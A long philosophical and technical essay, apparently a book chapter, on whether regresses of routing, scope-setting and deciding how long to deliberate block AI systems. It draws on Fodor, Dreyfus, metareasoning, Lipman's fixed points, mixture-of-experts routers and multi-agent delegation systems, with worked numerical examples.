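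Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* explains Fodor's argument with a mind that has only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Each module switches on when it meets a representation with the right mark, so something has to attach the marks. If one mechanism attaches both kinds, it deals with both triangles and squares, so it is less specialised than either module, and the mind does not consist only of specialised modules. If there are two mechanisms, one for each kind, something has to send the right representations to each of them, and the same question arises about whatever does the sending.

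The regress might end at the senses, if the eye already marked triangles and squares differently. Fodor thought this quite implausible for more abstract subjects. As Clarke explains, one of the best-known modules psychologists have proposed detects cheating in social exchanges, where a person who takes a benefit owes something in return. No sight or sound is common to all such exchanges. Some other mechanism would have to infer from subtle cues that an exchange was taking place, and Fodor doubted that a specialised mechanism with limited information could do so reliably.

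Sending a problem to the right module resembles making a scope decision, since both require a judgement about what belongs where. Fodor concluded that some part of the mind is not a module, not that minds are impossible, and he put a general reasoner in the middle with modules around it. An AI system could also have a general part. More discouragingly, Fodor claimed that nobody knew how a computer could do the general reasoner's work, which is to find the best explanation of the facts given everything one believes. In Papert's terms, that would be a theory barrier, not a Turing barrier.

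Clarke doubts that a general reasoner does the sorting even in people. A customer who becomes wary of a used-car salesman has probably not reasoned that she is in a social exchange where somebody may cheat. If the general reasoner had to handle every such detail, it would soon be overloaded.

### Specialists that find their own work

Perhaps modules can select their own problems, so that nothing has to send problems to them. Barrett and Kurzban point out in *Modularity in Cognition* that eyes and ears are both exposed to light and sound, but nothing has to sort the two, because eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound. Their main comparison, from Barrett's 2005 paper *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, is with enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. An enzyme shares a pool with many other kinds of molecule but acts only on those that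 fit its site, roughly as a lock accepts only the right key. It then releases the product into the pool, where a different enzyme may take it up. Enzymes can also attach chemical tags that change how other enzymes treat a molecule. On this view, Fodor's regress arises only because he assumed that information travels to the modules along fixed pipes, so that something has to direct it at each junction.

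An organiser built in this way could post "new prices from the caterer" where all its modules can read it. The budget module would respond to the prices, and a module that stores facts about the guests would respond to the mention of the caterer by posting the colleague's allergy. No part of the system would have decided beforehand that allergies were relevant. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, worked rather like this, with a shared memory that its designers called a blackboard. But it also had a scheduler, because more modules were ready to act than the computer could run at once.

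*Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) argues that the comparison with enzymes avoids the regress "only at a high cost", and that it does not explain how the mind responds to what representations mean as well as to their form. One possible problem is the number of tests. With a thousand modules and a thousand items in the pool, there are a million pairs to check, though a brain could check many of them in parallel. A worse problem is that every module needs a test that picks out the right items, which is easy to imagine for triangles but much harder for broken promises.

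Barrett and Kurzban answer that a module only has to respond to formal properties that usually go with its subject, and does not have to understand the subject itself. A face detector may need only a rough arrangement of features, and it will sometimes respond to things that are not faces. Similarly, a module that looked for the word "nuts" would flag many dangerous menus, but it would also flag an invoice for nuts and bolts.

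Collins (2005), in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, argues that massive modularity has no problem in principle with how modules get their inputs. Collins accepts that Fodor also raised a real empirical problem, but regards it as a problem for everyone. This seems right, because a general reasoner also has to recognise a social exchange, and calling it general does not explain how it does so.

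The general part of a mind could be simple. Carruthers, in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, imagines a module that accepts beliefs on any subject but can do very little with them. It takes the strongest current desire, P, and looks for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". If Q is something it can do immediately, it does Q. Otherwise it looks for a belief of the form "if R, then Q", and so on. After a fixed number of steps, it gives up and turns to the next desire. If the organiser wants the speakers to have lunch, and believes that they will have lunch if a caterer comes and that a caterer will come if it sends an email, it sends the email. The module never surveys all its beliefs. Like the General Problem Solver, it cannot tell that a subgoal is out of bounds.

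Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, adds that people may combine the results of different modules into sentences, and that inner speech then makes these sentences available to all the modules for conceptual thought at once. He was explaining how a modular mind could think flexibly, not how modules get their inputs, but if a sentence goes to every module, nothing has to decide beforehand which modules it is relevant to.

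Several modules may still respond when there are resources for only one. Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, suggests that they compete, and that the one with the most salient input tends to win. He imagines waking up and seeing that the street is wet. Normally he would infer that it has rained. But the street is washed on the first of every month, and today is the first. Sperber argues that he can remember this without a higher process directing him to. The date and the wet street are both active in his mind, and together they make the fact about the washing more salient, so the module that uses it gets the resources.

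The caterer's menu and a name on the guest list might bring the allergy to the organiser's attention in the same way. But the most prominent fact is not always the most relevant one, and a recent quarrel about the soup could easily distract the organiser from an allergy that nobody has mentioned for years. Sperber describes his proposal as a vague line of investigation that Fodor had not ruled out. That is enough to answer a claim of impossibility, but an engineer would need much more.

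### Routing by arithmetic

Many large language models of 2025 and 2026 contain systems that choose between specialised parts. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers, x. A series of layers changes this list step by step. In a *mixture-of-experts* network, a layer contains many small networks, called *experts*, and a *router* that picks a few of them for each token.

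The router has a list of numbers wᵢ for each expert *i*. It multiplies each number in x by the corresponding number in wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, sᵢ. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose that x is (1, 2) and that the lists for three experts are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). The scores are then 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the layer uses the top two experts, the router drops the third and rescales the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The output is

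y = 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x)

where E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the results from the two experts. The third expert never runs.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 36 layers with 128 experts in each, and its routers pick four experts per layer. Each token therefore passes through 144 of the 4,608 experts. The model uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion *parameters*, the numbers it acquired in training, to process each token. The list for each token has 2,880 numbers, so a router needs about 2,880 × 128 = 368,640 parameters, while an expert has about 25 million.

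Fodor was right that a mechanism which sorts everything must be less specialised than the parts it serves, and this router is. But it does not need a router of its own, because every token goes through it, and it is less than 2 per cent of the size of one expert. All 2,880 numbers go into the sum, so nothing has to decide beforehand which of them are relevant. Those that the router multiplies by something close to zero hardly affect the score.

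The word "expert" is rather misleading, though. When Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI examined one of these networks in 2024, they found no obvious match between experts and subjects. The network used much the same experts for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers, and the choice seemed to depend more on grammar and the form of the text. So selecting an expert does not identify the kind of task, still less establish whether a subgoal falls within it. The router would also select four experts for gibberish, so its always finishing is no evidence that it selects well.

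If the router does choose well, it is because training adjusts the router and the experts together to improve the model's prediction of the next token. Designers usually have to add a correction, because experts that the router happens to favour early on get more training, which leads the router to favour them even more. Like a human organiser's training, this process ends before the first request arrives and does not decide any particular case, even if an objector calls it the router's manager.

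A better objection is that the router's task is simple because earlier layers have done the difficult part. By the twentieth layer, they may have arranged the numbers so that a simple sum can separate one kind of token from another. This is probably true, and it means that the router alone does not explain much. However, there are only nineteen earlier layers, and they also consist of multiplications, additions and comparisons.

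### Dreyfus and language models

Much of that earlier work consists of interpreting words in context. In a step called *attention*, the model adds to the numbers for each token some of the numbers for the tokens before it, in proportions it calculates with the same exponential formula. The numbers for "knife" can therefore include information from "surgeon" in "the surgeon asked for a knife", and from "cook" in "the cook asked for a knife". The model does not have to identify a hospital or a kitchen before it starts interpreting "knife". Each layer refines the results of the one before, and after the last layer the model produces its prediction. The regress of contexts cannot start here, because the amount of calculation for each token is limited, however puzzling the context is.

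By 1992, when he wrote a new introduction to his book, Dreyfus had largely accepted that neural networks avoid his criticism of explicit rules. He now thought the difficulty lay in learning, because a network may generalise from its examples in a way no person would. That year he and his brother Stuart told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to find tanks in photographs of a forest. It had instead learned to detect shadows, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day. Dreyfus thought a network might require human needs and something like a human body to generalise as people do.

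The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith took a similar view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He agreed with much of Dreyfus's criticism of early AI, and thought neural networks were an improvement because they do not require a world already divided into neat objects. But he called what they do "reckoning", and reserved the word "judgment" for systems that are committed to getting the world itself right. He was writing before the current language models, but his distinction does not depend on how well a system performs. Better performance alone would therefore not refute it, and the distinction is no evidence that a machine could not organise a conference.

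A defender of Dreyfus can fairly say that AI became good at handling context only after researchers stopped writing the contexts out by hand. But language models also count against his claims about digital computers. In 1972 he put natural-language translation, along with riddles, in a group of intelligent activities he called "totally intractable". Digital computers now translate between languages every day, often well.

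The models learned to do this somewhat like the child computer. They started with more or less random numbers and learned from an enormous amount of text, without being given a hierarchy of contexts. The people who wrote the text had bodies and needs, so the models may have picked up some of the human sense of what matters secondhand. It is hard to say how much this differs from having that sense oneself, but for scope decisions the difference matters less than whether the model makes them correctly.

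Models do make mistakes about relevance. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and gave 185. The result is two years old and a poor guide to current models, but it is a useful example of how models fail. They promptly gave a wrong answer rather than getting stuck in a search for the right context.

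### Starting before the limits are settled

The first premise also assumes that a task has definite limits that a system can discover before it starts. Dreyfus casts doubt on this with a comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Traffic regulations permit some movements and forbid others, but they are not meant to prescribe every movement of every driver, and it is hard to imagine what complete regulations would be like. Dreyfus thinks that human activity is only as orderly as the task requires, and that the task is no more precise than the rules. If so, the department's request does not contain a complete list of what organising the conference involves, and the question of the caterer's contract may have no answer until somebody raises it.

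As Dreyfus argued, people may also discover what they needed only once they have it. A department might see the first draft of the programme and realise that it wanted a small workshop. An organiser that refused to start without a full account of the task's scope would be waiting for something that did not exist yet.

Dreyfus thought machines could not work in this way, because a machine has to consult a fixed table of objectives at set intervals. That was a fair description of many programs in 1972, but a program does not have to work like that. The organiser written in Soar considered the question of the contract only when it had two options and no rule for choosing between them. An organiser that sends the department a draft, reads the comments and revises its plan can also clarify the limits of its task as it works.

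So the first premise is false as stated, because a system can book the hall before it has considered the rail link. But a weaker version is true. Before a system does something that nobody can undo, such as cancelling the caterer's contract or sending a letter to the transport ministry, it ought to decide whether the action falls within its task. It can still draft the letter before making that decision, as long as it doesn't send it. The system then has to decide about each such action before taking it, rather than about every subgoal before doing anything. It is harder to say how long the system should think before sending the letter, because it could also spend time deciding how long to think.

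## Whether deciding how to decide ever ends

The conference organiser could think about its letter to the transport ministry for a minute or a week before sending it. How long to think is another decision, which could also get more or less thought, and so on. This regress is harder to dismiss than the chain of managers because it can arise within a single system. Weakening the first premise does not remove it either, since it can start again before every irreversible action. A deadline would end the thinking, much as a base case ends a recursive program, but somebody has to choose the deadline.

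Economists met the same difficulty in expected utility theory, under which people should choose whatever is best given everything that follows from what they know. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes a worry that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. The natural amendment is that people should choose the best way of deciding, taking its cost into account. But if the best action is too hard to find, the best way of deciding may be too hard to find as well.

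### What a computation is worth

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two AI researchers, proposed treating each piece of reasoning as something with a price and a benefit. The *value of a computation* is the expected gain in the final decision minus the cost of the time:

value = (expected worth of the choice after computing) − (expected worth of the choice without it) − (cost of the time)

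A computation that cannot change the choice has no benefit. If the organiser will keep the caterer whatever is in the old correspondence, reading it wastes time.

The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to work out, because it depends on what the program might learn, what it would compute next, and so on. Russell and Wefald therefore made simplifying assumptions. They assumed that delay lowers the worth of every action by the same amount, so the program can subtract the loss from delay separately. The program compares single computations, not sequences of them, and values each one as if it were going to act immediately afterwards. They also assumed that a computation changes the program's estimate of only one action's worth.

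The program can then make the same short calculation before each step and stop when no computation has a positive value. But it sometimes stops too early. Suppose that keeping the present caterer is worth 10. A new caterer is worth 2, plus 5 if the food is good and another 5 if the kitchen is safe for people with allergies, and each of these has an independent chance of one half. The new caterer is therefore worth 7 on average. Asking about only the food or only the kitchen cannot change the decision, since even good news would raise the average only to 9.5. But asking about both would reveal a caterer worth 12 one time in four, which is 2 more than the present one, for an average gain of ¼ × 2 = 0.5. If each question reduces the total value by 0.1, the program should ask both, but if it values the questions one at a time, it asks neither.

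### What a check can save

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a system could first compute whether the estimate is worth making. A simple numerical example shows why this regress need not continue forever.

Option A, keeping the caterer's contract as it is, is worth 10. Option B, renegotiating, is worth 4 or 14 with equal chance, depending on what the department has promised the caterer. Finding out costs 0.5. Without finding out, the organiser should take A, because B is worth only 9 on average. If it does find out, it can take B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, which yields

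½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12

on average, or 11.5 after the cost. The enquiry is therefore worth 1.5 more than simply taking A.

Now suppose that the organiser will make this enquiry by default, but can first check whether the enquiry is worth making. By default, its result is the value of the better of A and B, minus 0.5. No amount of thought can produce anything better than the better of A and B, so the check can improve the result by at most 0.5. Suppose the check itself lowers the result by 0.1. The organiser could also check whether to make the first check, but skipping the first check would gain at most 0.1. If the second check also lowers the result by 0.1, it is not worth making, and neither is a third.

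Even the first check may be a waste. With the numbers above, it would confirm that the enquiry is worth making and so change nothing. It can help only if the enquiry might turn out to be useless, perhaps because nobody remembers what the department promised. If the chance of this is p, the check saves 0.5p on average, which is more than the check itself uses only when p is greater than 0.2.

So each higher decision has less at stake, because it concerns only the time taken by the one below. Checks might also take less time at each level, say 0.1, then 0.02, then 0.004 units, and several might then be worth making. But a computer needs some minimum time for every step, so these times cannot keep falling. If the higher checks take longer, the series ends even sooner.

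This argument depends on several assumptions:

- The organiser's default is to enquire. If its default were to take A at once, it would miss an average gain of 1.5, and a check that prevented this could be worth that much.
- The cost of the enquiry has a known maximum. If an enquiry that should cost 0.5 might drag on for weeks, a check that prevented it could save far more than 0.5. The organiser can restore the limit by abandoning any enquiry that reaches it.
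- The first check is reliable. If it might wrongly cancel a useful enquiry, the mistake would cost 1.5 on average, and a second check that caught it could be worth more than 0.1.
- Money, time and the department's goodwill can all go on one scale.

The objector may complain that the organiser has to know the costs, the default and the reliability of its checks, and that finding these out takes thought that the example did not count. That is a fair complaint if the organiser has to go through the argument itself. But a programmer could go through it once and give the organiser a rule, such as "make enquiries that cost up to 0.5, and do not check whether to make them". The organiser would then stop in a sensible place without knowing why it was sensible. The programmer also had to stop thinking about the rule at some point. The example shows that a good stopping rule can exist, but it does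 not show that a system can always recognise one.

### Stopping at random

A system could also stop deliberating without knowing what resources any of its deliberation would use. On a web forum, one participant asked how reasoning based on an infinite stack of algorithms could finish in finite time. Another answered that the reasoner can stop as soon as it is confident enough, so it would finish with probability 1 even though every algorithm in the stack had some chance of running.

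The simplest version replaces confidence with a coin. The organiser always thinks at the first level, and after each level it tosses a fair coin and stops if the coin lands heads. It therefore stops after exactly *n* levels with probability (½)ⁿ. Let E be the expected number of levels. There is always one level, and half the time the organiser then faces the same prospect as at the start, so

E = 1 + ½E, which gives E = 2.

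The organiser goes past ten levels about once in a thousand decisions, and past forty less than once in a trillion. It has no maximum level, but on average it reaches only the second. It doesn't need to store an infinite stack, because it can construct each new level when the coin lands tails. A real machine would eventually run out of memory, but a limit of forty levels would almost never matter.

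However, the computation each level needs must not grow too quickly. Suppose each level takes twice as much computation as the one before. Level *n* then takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as much as the first, and the organiser reaches it with probability (½)ⁿ⁻¹, so every level adds the same amount to the expected total. With no limit on the number of levels, the expected total is infinite, even though the organiser is certain to stop.

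The original version, with confidence instead of a coin, needs another condition. Imagine a reasoner that becomes less sure of itself the longer it thinks, so that its chance of stopping is ¼ at the first level, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The probability that it never stops is

(1 − ¼) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = ½.

The regress is guaranteed to end if the chance of stopping stays above some fixed positive minimum at every level. This is easy to arrange, but it doesn't make the decisions any better. A system that flips a coin at each level to decide whether to stop will, on average, deliberate no longer about the caterer's contract than about the colour of the name badges.

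### Lipman's infinite hierarchy

The economist Barton Lipman treated the regress as a problem for people who model limited thinkers. If they assume that someone chooses imperfectly because thinking takes effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that the same person chooses perfectly between ways of thinking. Lipman asked whether a model could avoid this inconsistency without ignoring either the person's limits or their ability to think further.

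One of his examples offers a choice between $100 and a mystery sum. The mystery sum is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the number and understands the rule, so the information in front of him already determines the better choice. But he does not know which it is, because knowing some facts does not mean knowing everything that follows from them. The model grows as follows:

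1. The first set of options, D₀, contains the two actions, taking the $100 and taking the mystery sum.
2. The agent is unsure which is better, so the modeller adds ways of finding out, such as testing the number on a calculator and then choosing. The larger set is D₁.
3. The agent may also be unsure about these, since he may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits. The modeller adds ways of settling that, such as buying a book of algorithms, to produce D₂.
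4. The modeller repeats the process to produce D₃, D₄ and so on.

In each round, Lipman describes the agent's uncertainty about the present options, then expands the options to include every available way of reducing that uncertainty. He looked for a *fixed point*, a set of options that another round leaves unchanged.

Combining the options from all the finite levels usually does not produce a fixed point. Consider a procedure that starts with a computation from level 1, then runs one that first becomes available at level 2, then one that first becomes available at level 3, and so on. No finite level contains this procedure, because it uses computations that appear only at later levels, so the combined set does not contain it either. But it is a possible way of investigating the uncertainty that the combined set involves, so the next round has to add it.

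Lipman therefore continued the rounds beyond the finite levels, numbering them with *transfinite ordinals*, which extend counting past every finite number. He proved that a sufficiently long series always reaches a fixed point. The proof assumes a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Without that limit, the possible questions about any set of possibilities would always outnumber the possibilities, and no round could be the last.

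For a system like a computer, the series can be shorter. The combined set from the finite levels is already a fixed point if each computation has finitely many possible results and can draw on only a limited number of levels, and if there is a maximum number of steps. A deadline and a minimum time for each step would set that maximum. But even this shorter series has infinitely many levels.

The fixed point represents the agent's whole view of his situation, including every way he could improve that view. Lipman argues that the only reasonable assumption left is that the agent chooses whatever seems best to him. He could still be badly wrong, for example if he thought the calculator was useless when it could have given him the answer in a second.

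The agent could not follow any of this as a procedure, and Lipman says explicitly that the modeller goes through the sequence, not the agent. Similarly, a mathematician can describe a walk across a room as an infinite series (half the distance, then a quarter, then an eighth), but the walker does not have to calculate its sum. Lipman's theorem is even less useful as instructions because it is *nonconstructive*, meaning that it proves a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, so it does not explain how a machine could acquire good ones. A machine that tried to list infinitely many levels of options would never finish, and comparing the options would also take time. Lipman adds that no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

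His result therefore answers the charge that theories of limited thinkers contradict themselves, but it does not help an engineer decide when the organiser should stop. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) proves a related result about people who are unsure how to evaluate their options, unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. Under certain conditions, the levels converge on a definite value for each of a finite set of acts, and weaker conditions are enough if the hierarchy continues transfinitely. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) cites a less encouraging result by Philippe Mongin, in which a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation always leads to the same action, whatever the facts are, which makes deliberating pointless.

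### Having a good rule and being able to justify it

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that infinite hierarchies have little to do with the decisions people face. In his example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement can choose an amount, choose a way of deciding on the amount, or choose a way of choosing between those ways. Each higher level takes much more thought than the one below, and the benefits soon diminish. Adding levels makes a description of the saver's problem more complete but steadily less plausible.

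In 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for a choice that is good enough, which is called *satisficing*. To book rooms for the speakers, for example, the organiser could look at hotels one at a time and take the first that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of the hall, has three stars and serves breakfast. This saves a lot of thought, but somebody has to choose the limits and the search order, and decide when to relax the limits if no hotel meets them. People often deliberate about these things too, so Thorstad concludes that satisficing does not explain why the deliberation may stop.

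Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected value, and a method of choosing hotels is rational if no other method does, taking into account the time each method takes. These judgements can differ. The organiser might pass over an excellent $100 hotel because it is six miles away, and then take a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Thorstad would call this a poor booking, even if the method was the best one available.

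Thorstad finds the same pattern in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Thorstad thinks that the answer and the quick reasoning behind it are irrational, but that letting the quick reasoning go ahead may have been rational. Careful calculation takes time and effort, and people could avoid every error only by calculating every time. There is also evidence that people notice the risk of error. They take longer to answer such questions than similar ones without a tempting wrong answer, and they feel less sure of their answers.

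If Thorstad is correct, people can make a choice at one level without first approving it at the level above. They face a decision only at levels where they can do something about it, probably only the first few. At the twelfth level, it may be rational to do nothing, because thinking at that level would take too much effort and be too unreliable. Even when choosing between methods, people may not need elaborate beliefs about their own reasoning. A feeling that something is not quite right may be enough to make them check an answer.

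*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Lin, 2014) also starts from the fact that people do stop at some finite level, and tries to explain what would make it rational to stop there. Lin concludes that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and that a person is justified in ending it once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than one of the available acts. In the caterer example, a first check might be obviously worthwhile if the enquiry looked hopeless, but a second check at the same price would not be.

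Because of the word "obviously", the organiser is justified in stopping whenever the case for continuing is unclear. It does not have to prove that further thought would be useless, which could take any amount of further thought. But a careless thinker, to whom very little is obvious, might then count as justified in stopping almost immediately. To rule this out, a defender of the view would have to say what ought to be obvious to a reasonable thinker, and that standard comes from outside the thinker's own deliberation.

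The underlying disagreement is about whether an agent must be able to justify its stopping rule or need only have a good one. If it must justify the rule by reasoning, and must also justify how long it spent on that reasoning, then the regress returns and no finite agent is rational. That standard seems too strict, since people would fail it too. Thorstad's view fits the weaker requirement better, because his standards concern which option has the highest expected value at each level, and an agent could meet them without having worked out that it does.

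A machine that meets only the weaker requirement can organise a conference, but the department might reasonably ask whether ten minutes is long enough to spend on a contract. The organiser cannot settle this by citing its ten-minute rule. Testing the rule on a hundred old contracts would provide good evidence, but the department would still have to decide that a hundred was enough. An objector can therefore still doubt that a final check is possible, but cannot use this difficulty to show that the organiser can never stop.

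### Learning when to think

Good stopping rules have to come from somewhere, and people are unlikely to get most of theirs from a programmer or a philosopher. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn them. A full analysis of costs and benefits before every choice would usually take longer than using the most accurate strategy, and could start the regress. In their model, people instead learn to predict from a few features of a problem how well each strategy will work and how long it will take. The value of a strategy is then

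predicted reward − γ × predicted time

where γ is the value of a unit of time. This is Russell and Wefald's measure without the value of choosing at once, which is the same for every strategy and so makes no difference to the comparison.

Suppose that the organiser can skim a contract in 5 minutes or read all the correspondence about it in 20. Experience has taught it that, for a contract worth *f* thousand dollars, skimming yields a benefit of about *f* and reading yields about 2*f*. If each minute spent subtracts 0.1 from the benefit, skimming is worth *f* − 0.5 and reading is worth 2*f* − 2, so the organiser should read the correspondence if the contract is worth more than $1,500. Deciding how to decide here takes two small sums and a comparison, and the organiser does not have to consider how long to spend on them. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a simple network in the brain could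 make such a comparison in a fraction of a second.

A learner that always used the strategy with the best record might never discover that another was better. The model avoids this by treating its predictions as uncertain. For each strategy, it randomly draws one of the predictions that are plausible given its experience, with likelier predictions drawn more often. It then uses the strategy with the best drawn prediction. A strategy it has seldom tried has a wide range of plausible predictions, so the one drawn will sometimes be the best, and the model will try that strategy again. The model therefore does not need to decide separately how much to experiment.

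In one experiment, 100 people learned two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. In pilot studies, a comparison had taken people about 0.2 seconds in cocktail sort and 1.1 seconds in merge sort. But cocktail sort needs far more steps when a long list is nearly in reverse order. Participants practised both methods and then chose one for each of a series of new lists, knowing they would have to sort one of the lists by the method they had chosen for it.

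Participants chose merge sort for 82 per cent of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was faster. Cocktail sort was faster on nearly sorted lists, and they chose merge sort for only 30 per cent of the long ones and 27 per cent of the short ones. In all, 83 per cent of participants chose merge sort more often when it was better than when it was worse, compared with the 70.5 per cent the model had predicted. Models that learned only which method worked best on average failed, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. The best rival model reached 59 per cent, but only after the researchers gave it categories designed for this experiment.

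The model also reproduced an older finding about gambles. In 1988 John Payne and colleagues gave people either 15 seconds or unlimited time to choose between gambles. Under time pressure, people concentrated more on the most probable outcome. They also did this when one outcome was much more probable than the others, even though nobody told them whether their choices were good.

Lieder and Griffiths then tested whether people who were thinking too much would learn to think less when placed in an environment where deliberation was not worthwhile. They report that their four new experiments confirmed the model's distinctive predictions. People still manage their thinking imperfectly. In *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) compared people's choices between several gambles with the best strategies available to a mind with limited resources, and estimated that people used their mental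 resources at most 88 per cent as well as possible.

The method also works for machines. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) used it to choose between sorting algorithms, and it outperformed existing methods. Neither the program nor the people needed an endless series of strategies for choosing strategies.

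The learner does not choose everything, as an objector can point out. In the sorting experiment, the researchers gave the model its basic features, the length of a list and how nearly sorted it was, and fixed the procedure by which it learned. But the learner can use that procedure without first deciding to. Like a child's first responses, the procedure only has to be there and work reasonably well.

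A greater difficulty is that sorting gives unusually clear feedback, while the conference organiser's decisions about scope often give much poorer feedback. Both sorting methods always produced a sorted list, and the participants could feel how long each one took. If the organiser skims the caterer's contract and leaves it alone, it may never learn that the department would have welcomed a change. If it renegotiates and offends the caterer, the complaint may arrive a year later and go to somebody else. An organiser that learned mainly from quick successes could easily learn to stop thinking too soon, and a habit it formed while booking halls might serve it badly when it first writes to a ministry.

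## What AI agents that delegate work show

A bad habit in booking halls could not carry over into letters to ministries if separate systems did the two jobs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that AI could reach general intelligence in much this way, as a growing collection of *services* that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was arguing against the usual picture of advanced AI as one agent with goals of its own. One of the services develops new ones, so if nobody had built a service for negotiating with caterers, the collection could produce it.

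A service that makes other services must itself have a maker, but the chain of makers runs back through earlier software to human engineers. The maker's job is also bounded because, as Drexler points out, optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The maker can build a negotiating service, test it and stop, then build the next service without anyone having to build another maker.

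It is less clear what would choose the services for a new task. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler, thought that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. He thought the overseer that did this might therefore be the kind of general agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether it could compete with a unified one.

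Ngo also doubted that many complex tasks can be split into separate parts. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Because people use the same abilities for most of what they do, he expected merging services that needed similar abilities to be more efficient.

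These doubts about efficiency and safety support having an overseer as capable as a good organiser, but they don't show that the overseer needs another one above it. Both men were partly right about what followed. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer letters, which is closer to Ngo's expectation. But developers often start many runs of that model and give each a limited task, which looks more like a set of services.

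### How one run of a model delegates to another

Developers now use *agent* to mean a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a calendar. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. A *subagent* is a model run that another run, the parent, starts to do part of its task. The parent run writes instructions in ordinary language, and the subagent sends back a report. The parent is the subagent's manager, at least at first, because it decides what the subagent's task includes.

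Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind in some detail. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built it to answer research questions by searching the web and a user's files. It works as follows:

1. A lead agent reads the question, plans an approach and saves the plan separately, because the system cuts off the agent's working text at 200,000 tokens.
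2. The lead agent divides the question and starts a subagent for each part. It gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. The subagents search at the same time, assess what they find and report back.
4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether it needs more. If it does, it changes the plan or starts more subagents.
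5. Once it has enough, it leaves the loop. Another agent adds citations, and the user gets the answer.

The lead agent chooses the subgoals for a single level of subagents and ends the loop when it judges that it has enough material. It works out what falls within the user's question from the question itself and from instructions that Anthropic wrote beforehand, with no other agent to tell it. Each subagent therefore has only one manager above it, the lead agent, which manages its own task.

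That judgement was poor at first. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and kept going when they already had enough information. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the instructions. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. A programmer chose these stopping rules in advance, so the lead agent does not have to work out how long to spend deciding how long to search.

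Other mistakes came from vague delegation. The lead agent sometimes wrote only a short instruction, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The answer would have had gaps even if every subagent had finished promptly. Anthropic responded by making the lead agent describe each task more fully.

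### Calls within calls

A subagent could also start subagents of its own. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) studies a method that allows this, designed for texts too long for a model to read in one go, such as a collection of a thousand documents. A *recursive language model* stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and initially shows the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes a short program, which might cut the text into pieces, call a language model on each piece and store the answers. The model sees a shortened version of whatever the program prints, writes another program, and so on. The loop stops when a program assigns a value to a variable named Final, and that value is the answer.

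The model again chooses its own subgoals, but the researchers set the maximum depth. At depth 0 it can write programs but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, which have to answer directly. At depth 2 the models it calls can make calls of their own, and depth 3 adds another level. The lowest level is an imposed base case, so delegation stops there whether or not the subproblem is simple enough to answer directly.

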